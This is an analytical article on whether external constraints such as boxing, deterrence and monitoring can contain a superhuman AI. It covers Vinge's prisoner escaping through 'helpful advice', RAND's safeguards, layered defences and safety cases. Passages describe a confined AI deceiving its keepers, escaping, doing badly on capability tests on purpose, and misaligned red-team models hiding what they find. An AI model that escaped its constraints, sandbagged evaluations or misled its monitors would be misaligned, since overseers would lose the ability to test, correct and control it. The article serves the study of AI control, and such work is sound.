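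Sabotage also works differently from punishment, because a ruined training run leaves the government nothing to gain, whereas a fine lets an offender keep whatever it gained. In the break-even formula, the threat of sabotage acts mainly by lowering the government's chance of success, as confinement does for an AI. The threat gives a misaligned AI no reason to behave once it is running. But a government that expects its rivals to wreck a rushed project has less reason to rush, and its developers may then have more time to confine and test what they build.

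## The argument that external constraints set human against superhuman intelligence

Keepers who confine, deter or monitor an AI all have to anticipate what it might do. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, based their 2012 objection on this. They argued that external constraints pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that people should not be confident of winning. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

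1. A misaligned system has a reason to defeat a constraint that stands in the way of its goals.
2. The constraint will hold only if its designers foresaw the ways in which it could fail.
3. A system far more intelligent than the designers may find ways they did not foresee.
4. The designers should therefore not be confident that the constraint will hold.

Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that nobody would be justified in relying on external constraints, though the constraints might still hold. This claim is much weaker than that of Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, and it does not depend on the proof that containment is undecidable.

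The third premise is a problem even for designers who test their work carefully. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults remain in a program by having two teams search it independently. Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses in a container, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of what the first team found. If it also found 60 per cent of all the weaknesses, there are about 50 in total. The two teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain. But this estimate covers only weaknesses that people like the testers can find. If there are others that no human tester would recognise, both teams will miss them and the estimate will still be four.

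How much doubt is appropriate remains open. Even serious doubt counts against relying on a constraint much more than it counts against having one.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge (1993) had used a similar argument nineteen years earlier, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in reply to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler had suggested that people could constrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, and then examine and use their results safely.

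Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to jailers outside who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that, within years of subjective time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, one second for the jailers is about 11.6 days for the prisoner, and five years of planning would take less than three minutes of the jailers' time.

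The thought experiment is persuasive partly because the prisoner has only ordinary human intelligence and a lot of time. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" and contrasts it with "strong superhumanity", which would be a better mind as well as a faster one. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of experience, would arrive at any human insight. By the same reasoning, a strongly superhuman mind might have ideas that people would never reach, however long they thought.

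However, Vinge's prisoner has plenty of time to think but few chances to learn. If a jailer takes ten seconds to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost four months in subjective time, and cannot find out in the meantime whether the last idea worked. More thinking does not make up for a missing observation, just as nobody could work out a stranger's telephone number by thinking about it.

How much this helps the people confining a system depends on what the system already knows. Vinge's prisoner is human and understands how people react to advice. A system trained on human text would have much of this knowledge, but one developed in Chalmers's sealed world would have to learn it slowly.

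Vinge also takes the difference in speed as given, although an AI's jailers would control the computer it runs on and could slow it to their own speed or below. They would give up some of the benefit of a fast thinker, but doing so would remove the advantage his example depends on.

### Changing what the system stands to gain

The premise that a misaligned system has a reason to defeat its constraint is plausible, but that reason can be too weak to act on. Under the break-even formula, a system with poor chances of success and a good alternative does better by complying. Keepers may therefore be able to prevent an attempt by making compliance the better option for the system.

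In *Option control*, an essay on how people might limit what a superintelligence can do, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers offering an AI more for cooperating. He expects this to work only alongside other safeguards, because an AI that could easily take over would probably get more of what it was offered that way. He is most optimistic about offering goods that the AI wants soon and could not obtain in time through a takeover.

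This reply weakens as the system becomes more capable, because a system that has found a flaw its designers missed will rate its chances of escape higher than they do. The designers would then unknowingly offer it too little to cooperate.

Carlsmith also points out that an AI's motives, however strong, would not matter for preventing a takeover if the AI never had an option with any real chance of achieving one. Whether people can keep such options from a superintelligence depends on the other two premises.

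### Choosing the setting

The premise about foresight is too strong. A barrier can stop plans that nobody imagined, so designers need to know which routes lead out rather than foresee every plan. There are far fewer routes than things a system might try to do with them.

Designers also act before the AI does, and can choose a setting in which intelligence is less of an advantage. In tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, even to an opponent of unlimited intelligence, because neither side can force a win. Designers would like confinement to resemble tic-tac-toe as closely as possible.

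Designers are more likely to secure a container if it is simple. Suppose a container has 200 possible openings, and its designers have a 99 per cent chance of closing each one, independently of the others. They have only about a 13 per cent chance of closing them all. If they redesign the container to have ten possible openings, that chance rises to about 90 per cent, even though they are no more careful than before.

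The reply is that designers rarely know the rules of the real world as completely as they know those of tic-tac-toe. They also have to close every opening, while the system needs to find only one and can study the finished container for as long as it runs. The misconfigured tests of 2026 suggest that people overlook openings they would easily have recognised, so they probably also overlook some that are harder to see.

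*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defends a claim close to the third premise, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

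This shows at most that nobody can predict all of the decisions. A chess beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen, without being able to play like one. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible. He notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which move it would choose but could predict that it would try to win. They could also have predicted that it would never move a bishop like a knight. For confinement, predictions about what a system cannot do matter most, because keepers who know enough about its limits do not need to predict its choices.

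*Unpredictability of AI* quotes arguments on both sides about how much people can know about the limits of a superhuman intelligence. People understand some subjects well enough to identify limits that apply to any mind. For example, chemistry gives good reason to believe that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. People understand human psychology far less well, and they have often been surprised by the ways others found to influence them. Keepers can therefore be more confident in a steel barrier than in human guards.

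Another argument is that people of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, who had the same kind of brain but knew things the tenth century had no means of guessing. It would be rash to assume that our own science is complete. But the comparison exaggerates the danger from a confined system, because people of the twentieth century also had factories, laboratories and the results of hundreds of years of experiments. A twentieth-century physicist, alone in a tenth-century dungeon with no tools, would probably not have escaped.

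### Limits that bind any intelligence

Physics and mathematics apply to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have tried to build a programme of safeguards on this. They describe their report, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, as presenting a hypothesis that reliable safeguards are sensible and feasible. They do not claim that perfect defence is possible.

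Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow their method from security engineering, which builds protection from four components. Primitives are basic building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics, protocols define how the primitives work together, and practices keep the protocols usable in real organisations. The fourth component, the threat model, is an exact description of what the attacker can do. They propose to treat superintelligence as an extreme threat model and to look for primitives that would survive it, based on the limits of computation, information theory and the manipulation of physical objects.

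In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, at first finding stored keys and eventually inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment so that it gives off no readable signals, adopting codes designed to resist quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

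A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that Alice and Bob share in advance. Alice shifts each letter of her message forward in the alphabet by the next number on the list, and Bob shifts it back. If AIvan intercepts three coded letters, the original could be any of 17,576 (26³) combinations. For each of these, exactly one key would have produced the letters he sees, and all the keys were equally likely, so YES fits the evidence as well as any other three letters. A more intelligent eavesdropper does no better, because the coded letters contain no information about the message except its length.

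This guarantee holds only if the numbers are truly random, stay secret, and are used once. If Alice uses the same numbers for two messages, an eavesdropper can subtract one coded message from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two originals, which may be enough to recover both. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a forum post that proposes confining a superintelligence by cryptographic means, acknowledges that the one-time pad failed in practice during the Second World War. In the best-known case, the mathematics was sound, but Soviet officials mistakenly issued some pages of numbers twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read some of the messages.

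The pad also solves a different problem from confinement. It keeps a secret from an AI, whereas the keepers of a confined AI want to read its answers, and no law of physics prevents those answers from misleading them. A sealed room that let no signal out would remove that danger, but it would be as useless as a truly leakproof world, and its owners could not check that the seal was working. In the comments on the cryptographic proposal, someone asks how people would know whether such a box had worked, and the reply is that a superintelligence that got out would soon change the world dramatically, perhaps making it uninhabitable. That evidence would arrive too late to help the keepers prevent the catastrophe.

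Vermeer and Heitzenrater do consider that people may be the weak point. They hypothesise that an AI cannot count on persuading people, that it risks detection if it tries, and that requiring several people's approval makes persuasion harder still. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their report, quotes and doubts its conclusion that this can make the AI's chance of success "vanishingly small". The doubt is reasonable, because the calculation requires the people involved to have different weaknesses, and nobody has tested them against a superhuman persuader.

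The commentary's main criticism is that the recommended safeguards have already failed against humans. For example, attackers have reached computers that were disconnected from the internet. The commentary therefore rejects the report's suggestion that many existing safeguards might keep out an arbitrarily intelligent agent. The criticism is strong against existing installations but weaker against the hypothesis itself, because past failures mostly show that people applied a safeguard badly, not that the limit it relies on doesn't hold. Still, if people often apply safeguards badly, a superintelligence would not need to overcome that limit.

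Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept much of this when they describe the aim as imposing costs. Each layer of defence makes an attack take more time and resources, and gives people more chances to notice it and respond. This is useful, and it is compatible with Muehlhauser and Salamon's conclusion, because someone who expects only to delay and expose an attacker is not confident of stopping it.

People may also have other AI systems to help them. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. But people would then have to be able to trust the systems helping them.

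### How long, and against how capable a system

Keepers may need a constraint for only a few months while they test a system. A constraint with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given month would have a 94 per cent chance of lasting six months, but only a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Confinement that is too risky to use permanently may therefore still be sensible during testing.

This assumes a constant risk, but a system that is learning about its surroundings or growing in ability will become more dangerous over time. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure, because six months would give a prisoner as fast as Vinge's half a million years to think. Keepers who want to limit a system's opportunities should therefore count the computing time and conversations they allow it, as well as the weeks.

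A constraint may also need to hold only against systems below some level of ability. The third premise is about superhuman systems, and it is much less plausible for a system roughly as able as its keepers, who would also have the advantages of numbers, equipment and control over its surroundings. If Heylighen is right that a sealed system could not become superintelligent, the premise would never apply to the strictest boxes.

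In *Option control*, Carlsmith similarly thinks that general pessimism about boxing has led researchers to pay too little attention to limiting what AIs can do, especially AIs at or only somewhat above the human level. On full superintelligence, his view is close to Muehlhauser and Salamon's. His best guess is that the main difficulty is that such an AI has superhuman strategies available to it, and he is quite pessimistic about people relying heavily on such limits with only fairly weak AIs to help them. He finds it worryingly plausible, though not obvious, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage.

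However, a system's ability can vary by task. It might be far better than any human at proving theorems and worse than most at understanding how an office works, so "superhuman" in the third premise has to mean superhuman at finding ways around this constraint. A theorem-prover with no network connection and a narrow output could remain safe long after it had surpassed every mathematician.

If keepers rely on a constraint only up to a certain level of capability, they need to know when a system is approaching that level. They can test for this, but a system that wanted more freedom would have a reason to do badly on the tests. Trained systems have also developed abilities that their developers did not plan. Keepers should therefore set the limit well below the level at which they expect the constraint to fail. If they think a container would hold a system that scores below 80 on a test of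 relevant skills, and their measurements can be up to 15 points too low, they should stop relying on it at a measured score of 65.

### Whether success only delays the danger

Muehlhauser and Salamon also argued that even a constraint that works would only delay the danger. The team that used it would have a safe but restricted system, and other teams could later build similar systems with weaker safeguards.

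The other half of Drexler's proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, and Vinge had noticed a related problem with it. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without rules, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. He expected laws against building superhuman machines to fail for the same reason. The economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were, in his view, so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

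The chance that every team adequately constrains its system falls as the number of teams grows. If each team has a 95 per cent chance of success, and the teams are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about 77 per cent for five teams and 36 per cent for twenty. Later teams may also be less careful than the first, because safeguards are expensive. Help Net Security reports an estimate that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power used for the activity it covers, and a less careful competitor could save money by skipping it. Falling costs also allow more teams to compete. If the cost of building a given system halved every year, a project that cost $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in five years.

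This is a serious problem, but it affects alignment too. Building a well-aligned system does not stop another team from building a misaligned one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a careless or malicious person with a capable open-source model could remove either its alignment or its container.

Muehlhauser and Salamon could reply that an aligned superintelligence might protect people against later misaligned ones, while a confined one can act only through its keepers. That difference is real, but the aligned system would need great power to protect everybody, and people would have to be very sure of its values before giving it that power. The keepers of a confined system could also use its help to improve their own defences, to the extent that they could check its work.

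The argument has less force against safeguards that people build into the world instead of around a particular AI. If power stations and laboratories could be made to withstand a superintelligence, they would be protected no matter who had built it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers this the great attraction of RAND's approach. It also doubts that the approach is practical, because an enormous amount of infrastructure would need protection and few leaders are yet convinced of the danger. The work would take years, which would be too long if AI abilities grew very fast, and it might be useless against a system that developed entirely new weapons.

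Delay is also valuable if researchers use it to work on alignment, though without that work it only postpones the disaster. If they had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a dependable way to align advanced systems, a five-year delay would give them about a 41 per cent chance of finding one in time.

*Superintelligence 13* compared delay through confinement to slowing down AI research. A year gained through confinement could be more useful, provided the system stays confined, because researchers can study the advanced system itself rather than only weaker ones. They might learn whether their theories about its goals are right, or use it to show governments that the danger is real.

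The value of delay also depends on what competitors do with it. After OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the blogger thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had enough of a lead to hold back its next top models in return. If competitors do this, one company's caution gives everyone more time, but the cautious company mainly loses influence if they use the pause to catch up. In the same post, thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards would address the worry about teams with weaker safeguards, but a body founded by three companies could not by itself bind the others.

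### Constraints as one layer beside alignment

Many people who accept that no single constraint is reliable enough still want to use several safeguards together. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), called on governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and make systems secure by design. In August 2026, OpenAI described its own approach as combining alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, with security measures and monitoring.

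OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them.

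According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should track how often it recognises that it is being tested.
- For containment, they should invest heavily in isolated test environments and repeatedly attack them to find gaps.
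- For monitoring, they should watch the model's actions as they happen, with alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company. thezvi was unsure they would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

Containment and monitoring provide less protection as a model becomes more able. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that training leaves a model misaligned one time in ten. If the model is about as able as a human, containment might fail against a misaligned version 5 per cent of the time, and monitoring might miss 20 per cent of those failures. The chance that all three layers fail is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in a thousand. For a superhuman model, containment might fail 80 per cent of the time and monitoring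 might miss 90 per cent of those failures, which raises the combined chance to 7.2 per cent. The two external layers reduce the risk from the weaker model a hundredfold but reduce the risk from the stronger one by less than a third, so nearly all the protection against the stronger model comes from alignment.

This gives developers a reason to change the mixture as models improve, and they may also need to change it as a model moves from training into use. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important once the model has broader access. The company says the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on isolation alone, and it now thinks that training frontier models without live internet access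 is responsible.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through the isolation. This responds directly to the worry that human designers will overlook what a more intelligent system would find, since the testers are about as capable as the system to be confined. It works less well for a new model that is much more capable than any existing one. If the testers were misaligned, they also might not report everything they found.

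Monitoring is also limited by the speed of human response. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the responsible teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is fast for an organisation, but a prisoner as fast as Vinge's would experience more than a century in that time.

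Alignment differs from the other layers because a system that shares its developers' aims has no reason to look for gaps in its constraints. But developers still have to test whether a system is aligned, and a misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to deceive them. Testing alignment therefore also sets human against superhuman intelligence. Developers can avoid this only if they can find out what a system's values are before it can mislead them, or by a method that works regardless of its intelligence.

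The same difficulty applies to safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can test a wing until it breaks and expect the next wing of the same design to break at about the same load. An AI system, unlike a wing, could search for the weakest point in its safety case, and a more capable successor could be better at finding it. Evidence that a container held one system is therefore much weaker evidence that it will hold the next. In *Option control*, Carlsmith advises extreme caution about resting a safety case for a superintelligence mainly on limits to what it can do, unless people have superhuman help in finding and closing the gaps.
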